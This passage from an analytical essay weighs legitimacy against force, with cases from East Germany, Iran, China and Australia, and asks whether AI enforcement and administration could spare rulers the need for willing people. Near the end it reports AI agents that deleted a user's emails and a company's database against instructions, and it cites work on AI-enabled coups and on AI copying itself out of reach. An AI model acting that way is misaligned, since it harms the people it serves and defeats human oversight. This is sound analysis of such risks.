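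Surveillance also did social and economic harm. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring counties across East German district borders, where the density of informers differed for administrative reasons. Long after reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less and earned less. This supports Hurd's view that coercion reduces cooperation, because people who suspect their colleagues of informing have good reason to keep their ideas to themselves.

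In 1989 all this information did little to save the government. That June the Stasi estimated that there were about 2,500 active members of opposition groups, and it knew a great deal about them. On 9 October some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Most of them had never belonged to such a group, so lists of dissidents were of little use. About 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting, but some militiamen had refused to turn out, and the local commanders decided not to attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

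The Stasi failed even though its officers had reported the public's anger about shortages, travel restrictions and the faked local elections of that May. The leaders knew from surveillance what people thought, but they were unwilling to change course. Surveillance also couldn't ensure that armed men would fire on a crowd that might include their neighbours. Hume had made a similar point about the emperor, who relied on his guards' willingness to obey.

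East Germany fits the pattern described in *International Crises of Legitimacy* (Reus-Smit, 2007). Reus-Smit defines a crisis of legitimacy as the point at which a ruler has lost so much acceptance that it must regain acceptance, make up for the loss with coercion or bribery, or lose power. The crisis is chronic while force and payments keep the ruler in place without restoring acceptance, and becomes acute when they run out. East Germany had been in a chronic crisis for decades. Soviet tanks put down a workers' uprising in 1953, and from 1961 the Wall stopped people from leaving. The government also held down rents and food prices, partly with money borrowed in the West. By autumn 1989, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev would not send troops to rescue the government, and Hungary had opened its border with Austria, so people could get around the Wall. In late October, the head of state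 planning, Gerhard Schürer, warned that only to stop foreign debt from growing, the government would have to cut living standards by at least a quarter.

East Germany's experience doesn't prove that rule by force must fail. Its system worked for forty years, and the Chinese Communist Party kept power after soldiers fired on demonstrators in Beijing in June 1989. But after forty years East Germany still needed force as much as it had at the start, and for much of that time the whole system depended on the Soviet army as a reserve.

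### Two kinds of sceptic

Xavier Márquez, a political scientist in New Zealand, doubts that legitimacy explains such events at all. In *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy* (2016), he argued that the word lumps together many reasons why people support or put up with a government, and that explanations improve when researchers study those reasons separately. People may obey because they expect others to obey, because they take part in public rituals, or because they have no better alternative. Saying that they also find the government legitimate may add nothing to the explanation.

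The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1991 that people in Eastern Europe had hidden their dislike of communism, so nobody knew how widely others shared it. The fall of East Germany fits his argument. Few people there can have stopped believing in the government between September and October 1989, but they learned how many others opposed it, and each larger march in Leipzig made the next one safer to join. If Kuran is right, a government can survive for decades with hardly any legitimacy and then fall within weeks for reasons unrelated to any change in people's belief in it.

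Márquez's argument is strongest against historians who infer from a government's fall that it had lost its legitimacy. It works less well against researchers who measure belief first, as Tyler did, though Tyler's measures are weak. A ruler who accepts most of Márquez's argument may still want to know why people obey, because obedience that rests on expecting others to obey can end suddenly, as it did in Leipzig.

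Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth raised a different doubt, about relations between states, in *World Out of Balance* (2008). They examined the constraints that theorists of international relations expect a dominant state to face, including the need for legitimacy, and concluded that these had done little to limit the United States. In 2006 the country accounted for 46 per cent of the world's military spending at a cost of about 4 per cent of its own output, according to Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth's *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (2009). A state with that advantage can usually act alone if it has to.

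The aftermath of the Iraq invasion largely supports them. In May 2003, two months after the war began, the Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers and lifted its sanctions on Iraq. No member voted against the resolution, though several had bitterly opposed the invasion. Most of the opposed governments also kept trading with the United States and cooperating with it against terrorism.

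But a state can be free to do something and still pay more for doing it. If allies had covered 88 per cent of the first year's cost of the Iraq War, as they had in 1991, the United States would have saved about $47 billion, or only about 0.4 per cent of American output that year. Legitimacy may therefore save a dominant state a lot of money without restraining it, because the state can afford to forgo the saving. Brooks and Wohlforth's finding is compatible with the saving being real, but it suggests that the more dominant a state is, the less the saving will affect its decisions.

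### When force is cheap

Hurd's general claim that force takes more resources than authority is too simple for these cases. Neither the German occupation of France nor the East German government had much legitimacy of its own, yet the Germans ruled France with a few thousand police, while East Germany needed one security employee for every 180 citizens. The Germans needed fewer of their own staff largely because they took over a working state whose officials mostly stayed in their jobs, much as the British relied on Indian clerks and soldiers. The East German government had to recruit and pay its own watchers, and it watched far more of everyday life.

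What a ruler wants from people also affects how hard it is to rule them by force. The Germans wanted francs, coal and factory goods, which a small number of officials could count. They did not need French workers to be loyal or inventive. In Iraq after 2003, the United States wanted a stable government that Iraqis would defend, which was much harder to extract. By early 2007 the coalition had trained and equipped about 331,000 Iraqi soldiers and police, but the Defense Department estimated that only half to two-thirds of that number were present for duty, according to Christoff.

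Force was also cheaper over short periods and where people could not leave or organise. Germany's profits lasted four years and depended on closed borders and isolated resisters. Once East Germans could travel west through Hungary and see one another in the streets, the same number of Stasi officers could control much less. A ruler who needs only measurable goods, for a few years, from people who cannot escape or act together has little financial reason to seek their acceptance.

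All of these rulers needed some people to obey them willingly, or at least reliably, while they coerced the rest. The French policeman, the Stasi typist and the Leipzig militiaman all earned wages, and any of them could have refused an order. The cost of force therefore depends heavily on how many such people a ruler needs, and machines that could watch and punish in their place would reduce that number.

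## Does automated enforcement make willing obedience unnecessary?

In the model of the monitoring saving, a population that believes in a rule saves the ruler N × c × m/F on checks. The saving is proportional to c, the cost of one check. When a police officer or inspector does the checking, c is mostly wages. Automated enforcement, in which machines detect and penalise rule-breaking with few or no human officers, could reduce c to a small fraction of its current level.

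### When checks become cheap

Suppose nothing else in the earlier example changes: 1,000,000 subjects, a gain of 100 from breaking the rule, a penalty of 1,000, a conviction (m) of 80 among believers, and a price of legitimacy of 2,000,000.

| Cost of one check | Cost of checking without belief | Cost of checking with belief | Saving | Saving minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | +2,000,000 |
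| 25 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | −1,600,000 |

If willing people supply nothing beyond obedience, the ruler breaks even on legitimacy when a check costs 25. If a check costs 5, legitimacy is worth buying only if the cooperation benefit, B, is at least 1,600,000. As the cost of a check approaches zero, so does the monitoring saving, and the net value of legitimacy approaches B − R, the cooperation benefit minus the price of legitimacy.

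Concessions also become harder to justify. The cheapest concession in the Gramscian example cost 500,000 and saved 2,000,000 on checks. If each check cost 5, it would save only 200,000, so the ruler would refuse even that one.

Cheap checks also let a ruler punish less harshly. If each check cost 1, the ruler could check everybody for 1,000,000, and a penalty of 100 would then be enough to deter them. People may resent a small, certain fine less than a ruinous one that is rarely imposed.

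Better prediction, however, can make partial legitimacy more useful. If only half the population believes the ruler is legitimate, the ruler saves nothing unless it can tell believers from the rest. Software that predicted who was likely to break the rule would let it do so. But if each check cost 5, the ruler would save only 200,000 this way, a tenth of what it would save if each check cost 50.

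### Facial recognition in Chinese cities

The best evidence that AI helps a government control people without their consent comes from China in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied local police purchases of facial recognition, an earlier technology than today's language models. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from facial-recognition firms. In one August 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

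Police bought more facial recognition AI in the quarter after local unrest. This makes its effect on protests hard to measure, because police have the most of it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might show more protests where there was more facial recognition, even if the technology reduced them.

Beraja and colleagues therefore relied on the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which the police cannot influence. They used a statistical procedure to find which combinations of 18 weather measures and unrest elsewhere in China that day best predicted local unrest. They then tested whether the same weather favourable to protest produced less unrest in prefectures (administrative areas below the province) whose police had already bought more AI.

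An increase of one standard deviation in the police's stock of AI, a fairly large difference between prefectures, cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras without the AI had no clear effect.

The size of the effect is uncertain: in the simplest version of the analysis, the plausible range for the AI alone runs from almost nothing to about half. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so prefectures that bought a lot of police AI may have differed in other ways, such as having tougher officials. Beraja and colleagues checked several such explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the police did not reduce unrest, which suggests that a general taste for technology was not responsible. Allowing for past police hiring did not change the result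 much either. *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, MIT News' account of the study, repeats the researchers' admission that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest.

A year after buying AI, police departments hired significantly fewer people, and desk officers made up a larger share of the new hires. This finding matters most for the cost of rule. One would expect it if cameras replaced patrols while somebody still had to examine the results. But the study does not calculate the departments' total spending on staff, software and cameras, so it cannot show that control became cheaper overall.

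Beraja and colleagues also caution that China's political stability does not yet rest mainly on AI. The Communist Party has many other means of control, and economic growth gave many people a selfish reason to put up with the Party. Besides, the study measured protests, and a prefecture might have fewer protests but just as much tax evasion.

### Software that reads

Facial recognition can identify someone in a crowd but cannot reveal what that person thinks of the government. The Stasi needed people to read letters and transcribe calls to learn what citizens thought. Language models can interpret the meaning of a message, including sarcasm and allusions that a search for banned words would miss.

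Governments have begun to try this. In March 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples of content for a language model to flag, including a complaint about police officers extorting local businesspeople. In February 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media for calls to protest and claimed to be sending its findings to Chinese security agencies. In October 2025 OpenAI described a user who wanted help with a proposal to track Uyghurs considered high-risk by comparing transport bookings with police records. These cases show what officials and contractors wanted to build, but not how well it worked.

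The reading itself now costs very little. A study by the psychologist Matthias Mehl and colleagues (2007) found that American and Mexican students spoke about 16,000 words a day. AI companies charge by the token, a word fragment, and 16,000 words is roughly 21,000 tokens. In April 2025 OpenAI began selling a small language model that read a million tokens for 10 cents. At that rate, reading a transcript of everything one person said in a year would cost about 80 cents. For 16.4 million people, the population of East Germany in 1989, it would cost about $13 million a year, or roughly $140 for each of the Stasi's full-time employees.

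Obtaining the transcripts would cost far more. OpenAI's cheapest transcription service in 2025 charged 0.3 cents a minute, or nearly $2 billion a year for the same population. A state with its own software and computers would pay less, and it wouldn't need to transcribe the many thoughts people already put in writing. But the state would still need access to their phones and conversations.

The state would also have to deal with mistakes. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand each day, it would produce 16,400 daily false alarms. Officers could not investigate them all, and punishing people without investigation would weaken deterrence, because in the model obeying makes sense only if it lowers a person's chance of punishment. If the state punished 30 per cent of rule-breakers and 25 per cent of everybody else, breaking the rule would add only 5 percentage points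 to the risk. That is an expected loss of 50, against a gain of 100 from breaking the rule, so nobody would be deterred even though the state was punishing hundreds of thousands of people.

There is much less evidence about what such systems save in practice. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared how governments build and oversee six AI systems for surveillance and policing, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a Chinese system that combines data for the security forces. They write that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, which is plausible, but they do not measure the reduction.

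### Iran's dress rules

Iran's authorities learned to identify rule-breakers electronically but had much more trouble making them obey. Women in Iran have had to cover their hair in public since the early 1980s. In September 2022 the morality police detained Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman, over her headscarf. She died in custody, and protests spread across the country. Gulf News' *Iran's women are ditching hijab. Why regime dares not stop them* cites a United Nations committee's report that security forces killed more than 550 protesters, at least 68 of them children.

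After the protests, the authorities used more electronic enforcement. UN investigators found that the authorities had flown drones over public places and installed facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university, according to the Irish Examiner's *Iran electronically scans women for headscarf violations, UN report warns*. The police also offered an app called Nazer, which lets citizens vetted by the authorities report women they see without a headscarf, as one of the investigators explained in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC Press Conference* (2025).

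Biometric Update's *Iran marries surveillance infrastructure, national ID to control population* describes research on enforcement in Iran. A Nazer user sends the police a car's number plate and location, and the police send a warning or a fine by text message. In a 2025 campaign, police identified women from vehicle records, phone data and the civil registry, without needing to scan faces. The camera network was limited, so they also relied on human informants.

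Many women nevertheless stopped covering their hair. Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* reports that by 2026 the patrols had largely vanished from the streets and uncovered hair was common, though the law remained in force and the change was uneven. In September 2026, Arab News reported in *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* that the government was still reluctant to act, even though hardliners wanted stricter enforcement.

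A small addition to the model suggests why detection may not have been enough. Suppose the ruler detects every violation for free but can punish only 20,000 people a year. If 100,000 people break the rule, each has a 20 per cent chance of punishment and an expected loss of 200. That exceeds the gain of 100, so they stop. If 500,000 people break it, the chance falls to 4 per cent and the expected loss to 40, so they carry on. The tipping point is 200,000 people, where the expected loss equals the gain. With the same police force and perfect cameras, the ruler can therefore face either near-universal obedience or mass defiance, depending on how many people expect others to break the rule.

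If people believe in the rule, with m at 80, their remaining temptation is only 20. The ruler then needs the capacity to punish only 20,000 people. Even if all 1,000,000 broke the rule at once, each would face an expected loss of 20, just enough to deter them. Without belief, the ruler would need the capacity to punish 100,000 people to get the same deterrence. Legitimacy saves the ruler the capacity for 80,000 punishments, however cheap detection is. If that capacity costs 50 per punishment, the saving is 4,000,000, as large as the original saving on checks.

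Iran's government has tried to get more effect from punishing fewer people. In *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*, Karimi and Lister report that the government closed at least seven cafes and restaurants in Tehran on 19 July 2026 for not enforcing the dress code, and ten cafes in South Khorasan province. A cafe owner is easy to find and has a business to lose, like the factory owners Germany pressed into cooperating in occupied Europe. In June a court sentenced a popular singer and eight members of her band and production team to 74 lashes over a performance she streamed online with her hair uncovered.

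War with the United States may explain some of the leniency, since the government had more urgent uses for its police, but probably not all of it. Iran had approved tougher penalties and more surveillance in 2024, and the Supreme National Security Council halted them before the 2026 war, apparently because the government feared another uprising. The outcome is still unsettled. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* describes a new court for "moral security" in the capital and cites a BBC Persian report that the morality police had returned.

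Iran is also an imperfect test of a government that people reject, because people can accept a government and still reject one of its rules. At the height of the war, women with uncovered hair appeared at pro-government rallies, and one said she was proud of her husband in the military. Iran also lacked the cameras, and probably the software, that a leading AI power could use. Its experience is good evidence that identifying people does not by itself make them obey, but it is weaker evidence about a state that could punish as easily as it detects.

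### Automatic punishment

China has made one kind of punishment nearly automatic. Its courts keep a blacklist of people who have not obeyed their judgments, many of them debtors, and booking systems block them from buying certain tickets, so no officer has to arrest anyone. According to official figures, the authorities blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy air tickets and 5.5 million attempts to buy train tickets in 2018. A state that controlled digital payments could take a fine from someone's account as soon as she broke a rule, and the limit of 20,000 punishments in the example would disappear.

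Punishments of this kind work because people depend on services that the state can withdraw. For the same reason, they are expensive to use on very large numbers of people. A government that stopped half a million workers from travelling would lose much of what they produce and give them a common grievance. The debtors on the Chinese blacklist, by contrast, mostly got there one at a time, for separate reasons, and many other people probably thought they deserved it.

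In London, a government that most people accept used cameras to enforce an unpopular rule. In August 2023 the city extended its £12.50 daily charge on the most polluting vehicles to the outer suburbs. Cameras enforce the charge by reading number plates. Opponents cut cables and stole cameras, and the police recorded 510 such crimes between April and the end of August. But in the first month after the extension, about 95 per cent of vehicles seen in London met the emissions standard. Most had met it before the extension, and the city also paid people to scrap older vehicles. Still, the cameras worked despite the opposition. Drivers who ignored their fines could expect courts and bailiffs to pursue them, and these cost less to run where most people accept their authority.

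Drivers also adapt to cameras. In a 2017 study of British speed cameras, the economist Cheng Keat Tang found that they reduced accidents by 17 to 39 per cent within 500 metres. More than 1.5 kilometres away, the benefit faded and accidents may even have increased, perhaps because drivers sped up again. Putting cameras on every road would make this kind of evasion harder, but drivers might then use false number plates, which the state would also have to pay to detect.

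Because people adapt to enforcement, the cost of a check depends partly on legitimacy. People who reject a rule share tricks for avoiding it, while those who accept it have no reason to disable the camera and may report a neighbour who does. Suppose that in the model, evasion doubles the cost of a check from 5 to 10 when people do not believe in the rule. Checking then costs the ruler 1,000,000 without belief and 100,000 with it. The saving of 900,000 is over twice the saving in the table, but still less than half the cost of legitimacy.

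### What watched people hide

Evasion by silence is harder to fix. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma", in which the more people fear a ruler, the less he can trust what they tell him about their support. Surveillance records what people say when they think the ruler isn't asking. But once they know that a machine reads everything, they have reason to speak as carefully to friends as to officials.

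There is some evidence of such caution even in countries where the risk of punishment is small. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that people visited Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism much less often after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013, even though reading them was legal. Some of the fall may have had other causes, but it was sudden and coincided with the revelations.

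Self-censorship might suit a ruler who only wants silence, because people who dare not complain to one another will find it hard to organise. But it also makes it harder for a ruler to learn which policies are failing. If farmers stop mentioning that the harvest is bad, the output of a language model trained on their messages will wrongly indicate that the harvest is fine.

A ruler with enough data could rely less on what people say. Satellite images show the state of the crops, and purchases, travel and electricity use are harder to fake than opinions. Such data would probably solve much of the problem of getting accurate information about things that leave physical traces. It would be less useful for predicting which of several generals people would follow in a crisis, since people may not know this themselves until they see what others do.

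### Distrust and effort

Watching people can also make them less willing to help. In a laboratory experiment described in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) paired students in Zurich. One student, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal. The principal received two points for each point given. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice free or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have imposed the minimum.

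| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when left free | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Under mild control, the principal received about half of what he would have received by leaving the agent alone. The strictest minimum left the principal better off, because the extra amount it forced selfish agents to give was larger than the amount the others held back. Most of the agents who gave less said they took control as a sign of distrust. When the experimenters set the minimum, so that it revealed nothing about the principal, agents did not hold back in the same way.

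Later experiments found a weaker effect. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the two versions with the lower minimums, using 476 participants. They again found that control made some people give less, but usually not by enough to make control a bad choice for the principal. The table is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

Citizens may react to governments in a similar way. In spring 2020 Schmelz surveyed 4,799 Germans about measures against Covid-19. People were less willing to be vaccinated or use a contact-tracing app if the government made it compulsory than if it were voluntary, especially if they did not trust public institutions. For some other measures, such as limiting contact with others, compulsion made little difference. Respondents were only saying what they would do, and the government could have checked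 compliance with some measures more easily than with others.

The experiment partly supports a ruler's reliance on machines. Automated enforcement is more like the minimum of 20 than the minimum of 5, because it can force nearly everyone to pay their taxes in full or keep to the speed limit. If it applies to everyone and has existed for years, people may also stop taking it as a personal sign of distrust, just as the agents did not take the rule that way when the experimenters set it.

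But the principal in the experiment could see exactly how many points he received. No ruler can set a minimum for good judgement or initiative, so people who feel distrusted can withhold both while doing everything the cameras check. In the model, if each check costs 5, a fall in m from 80 to 40 would cost the ruler only 200,000 in extra checks. If the cooperation benefit were 3,000,000 and distrust reduced it by a third, the ruler would lose 1,000,000, five times as much.

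A ruler could limit this loss by watching only what it can measure and leaving its engineers, analysts and officials to work in private. It would then have to trust the people best placed to harm it. If it watched them anyway, the loss would depend on how much of their work machines can do.

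## Can AI-run administration replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs?

Under AI-run administration, AI systems take over officials' work, including benefit decisions, policing and defence. If they also took over all other work that depends on willing people, the cooperation benefit (B in the model) would fall to zero. If checks also took few resources, a selfish ruler would have little reason to seek legitimacy.

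### Arendt's robot soldiers

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt considered an extreme version of this possibility. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an essay she later expanded into the book *On Violence*, she wrote that no government "exclusively based upon the means of violence has ever existed". By power she meant people's ability to act together, which depends on numbers, whereas violence depends on tools. A man with a gun can rob a bank, but he needs other people's support to govern a country. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Slave owners, who were always outnumbered by their slaves, relied on solidarity with one another.

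Arendt thought revolutions showed this most clearly. Governments have always been so much better armed than rebels that improvements in weapons hardly matter. But this advantage lasts only while soldiers are willing to use the weapons. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, arms passed to the rebels within hours. When student protests shook France in 1968, President Charles de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals. Arendt thought he had to win their support with concessions because commands would not have been enough.

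The one exception Arendt allowed was robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might let one man with a push-button destroy anyone he pleased. Such a ruler would not have to lead his guards "by their opinion", as Hume thought even emperors must. Arendt also quoted a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later, armies still consist mostly of people, which is a reason to be wary of such forecasts.

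People would still have to build, program and maintain the robots. Roger Berkowitz raises this point in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), but thinks programmers and electricians could justify their jobs to themselves more easily than soldiers could justify killing dissenters. This is plausible, since a technician who updates software may never see whom it helps to kill. Good wages might be enough to keep her working.

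Arendt also raised a problem that robot soldiers would not solve. She thought that Stalin's officials abandoned mass terror after his death because they feared it would paralyse the country, even though it was very good at preventing uprisings. Robots that can shoot strikers cannot necessarily do the strikers' jobs, so to do without willing people altogether, a ruler would have to automate the administration and the economy as well as the army.

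### Orders that people refused

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could make it possible to replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons and planning strategy, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

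Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to produce things. The argument that AI could replace them is that a ruler has to earn and keep people's allegiance, whereas developers could train AI systems to obey one person. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who had helped him to power. He might not need to automate the whole army first, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces stayed out.

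South Korea's failed martial law shows how human reluctance can hinder a ruler. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the case. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional power to make him lift it.

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes the officers who held back. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let helicopters carrying troops enter Seoul's airspace because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. This delayed them by about 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring lawmakers out of the Assembly, but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. Seven legal officers objected to seizing the election commission's servers. According to The Diplomat's *The Martial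 Law Crisis* (2025), a brigade commander kept live ammunition from his own soldiers. The lawmakers voted to end martial law at 1:02 a.m., about two and a half hours after Yoon had declared it.

Many others neither refused nor fully obeyed. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* describes soldiers and police who carried out illegal orders half-heartedly. Won counts the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, among those who resisted, because he did not arrest lawmakers as ordered. But Cho had sent police to the Assembly, and the Constitutional Court later removed him for carrying out orders he knew were unlawful, according to Newswav's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*. Working slowly takes less courage than refusing outright, so rulers probably encounter it more often. An AI system that had accepted an order would have no such reason to work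 slowly.

It is hard to know how much the refusals mattered, because crowds also gathered at the Assembly, lawmakers got inside quickly, and the plan was poor. The Diplomat reports that field commanders received orders as vague as "occupy the National Assembly". With clearer orders and more preparation, the same officers might have obeyed.

Kim's refusal also suggests that automation need not remove this check. He would not approve the flight without knowing its purpose, and air-traffic software could apply the same rule with no career to lose. The check would then depend on the president being unable to change or override that rule. Forethought recommends training government AI to obey the law and preventing any one person from commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. A self-interested ruler would resist both proposals, and a head of state could argue that the military's AI should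 obey the commander-in-chief.

### States that need fewer citizens

Rulers might stop needing people even if nobody planned a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states depend on them for labour, taxes and military service. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights. The paper cites South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after about two generations.

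If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Automated police could not refuse orders and could break up protests before they became dangerous. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters or restricting their freedom. Competition would push states toward automation, because a country that kept people in jobs that machines did better might fall behind its rivals. In the model, B would shrink over many years for reasons unrelated to legitimacy, until some later ruler noticed that legitimacy was no longer worth maintaining.

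Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with "rentier states", which rely mainly on outside income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending reduce people's demands for accountability, and that oil money pays for repression.

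Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. They followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments in producing countries took control of income that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money. A government that taxed AI profits heavily might become less dependent on its citizens, while one whose AI companies kept their profits or were based abroad might not.

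There is stronger evidence that oil helps existing dictators survive than that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. This suggests that countries with strong institutions when AI income arrives may keep them, but the comparison is limited because Norway still taxes its workers and needs them to run the state.

Oil-rich rulers also keep paying for acceptance. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, benefits and jobs, including 60,000 posts in the Interior Ministry, which runs the police. The king offered his subjects money but hardly any political power. He also had reason to fear them, since the men he would have needed to put down an uprising were his subjects too. A ruler with automated police would have less to fear, but might also be rich enough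 to keep people comfortable on a tiny share of its income.

### How much of the work machines do

As of October 2026, no state is close to running without its people. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year.

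Governments mostly use AI to help officials. It drafts and summarises documents, answers routine questions, and picks out tax returns or benefit claims for checking. The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 571 the year before. The count is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because a chatbot for a single office counts the same as a system that screens millions of claims.

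Armed forces have begun to use general-purpose AI in combat operations. According to Forethought, Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, was reportedly used in the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and later to help choose targets in Iran. The raid still needed pilots and soldiers willing to carry it out.

### What Australia's government got from automation

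Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme shows what can happen when a government removes officials from decisions before it has a good substitute. The scheme used simple arithmetic, without any AI, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits.

Before the scheme, officials compared benefit claims with tax records and investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year themselves. From 2016, a computer system made the comparison and sent letters, at times about 20,000 a week. People who got a letter had to prove they owed nothing, often with payslips several years old.

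The error was in how the system estimated income. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave annual totals, so the system often divided the total by 26. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system would treat her A$26,000 for the year as A$1,000 every fortnight. She would appear to have worked while claiming benefits, and the department would demand money back even though she had reported everything correctly.

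Recipients complained, campaigned and went to court. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case and stopped relying on averaging alone. A federal judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay A$475 million more. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme, which ministers had expected to save billions, had cost more than it saved.

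Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and in 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on these cases, told the head of her department that the system was producing false debts. Dahl and Lindblom thought force was a poor way to get this kind of help, and an administration without people like Taylor might never have received these warnings. But her superiors kept the scheme going, and a ruler who ignores such warnings gains little from having willing officials.

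A dictator might also have considered Robodebt a success. It collected A$751 million, and the government had to return the money only because Australians could sue it and vote against it. In a country without independent courts, people who rejected such a scheme might have been able only to hide their income. The scheme is therefore good evidence that automation can be expensive for a government bound by law, but weaker evidence about one that answers to nobody. Even a dictator would have been misled, because the false debts made honest people look like cheats.

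The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had similar consequences, though officials played a larger part. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly because of a risk-scoring system that used Dutch citizenship as a factor. It often demanded that families repay all their benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a small paperwork mistake. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and compensation has since cost billions of euros. Yet the prime minister's party won the election two months later, so even in a democracy the political penalty can be modest.

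Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because nobody in it can be held responsible. She thought this made it especially tyrannical and a powerful cause of unrest. Automation could leave people with even fewer officials to blame, though in both scandals they blamed the government. Whether people would accept a machine's decisions is a separate question.

### Machines that do something else

A ruler also needs machines that follow instructions. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, do not always do so. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety at Meta, wrote that an agent had deleted many of her emails after she told it to do nothing without her approval. In April the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, said that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and backups during a routine task.

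Neither case involved a government, and a careful government would give its agents fewer powers. It could, for example, require a person to approve every serious step. But then it would need many approvers, and some might refuse, as Colonel Kim did.

AI guards can also be more likely than human guards to fail all at once. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 human guards, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of disobeying a particular order. About ten will disobey, and the other 990 can restrain them. If the ruler instead has 1,000 copies of one AI system, which all respond to the order in the same way and have a 1 per cent chance of misreading it, there is a 1 per cent chance that none obeys. The average number of failures is ten in both cases. In practice, human guards are not fully independent, since each watches what the others do, and a ruler could reduce the risk of total failure by using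 several different AI systems.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, concludes that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rule through threats and appeals to loyalty, but an AI agent cannot fear prison or feel devotion to the Party. It may also be able to move or copy itself out of reach. Automation would also leave many citizens without useful work, which would be dangerous for a government whose acceptance depends on rising living standards.

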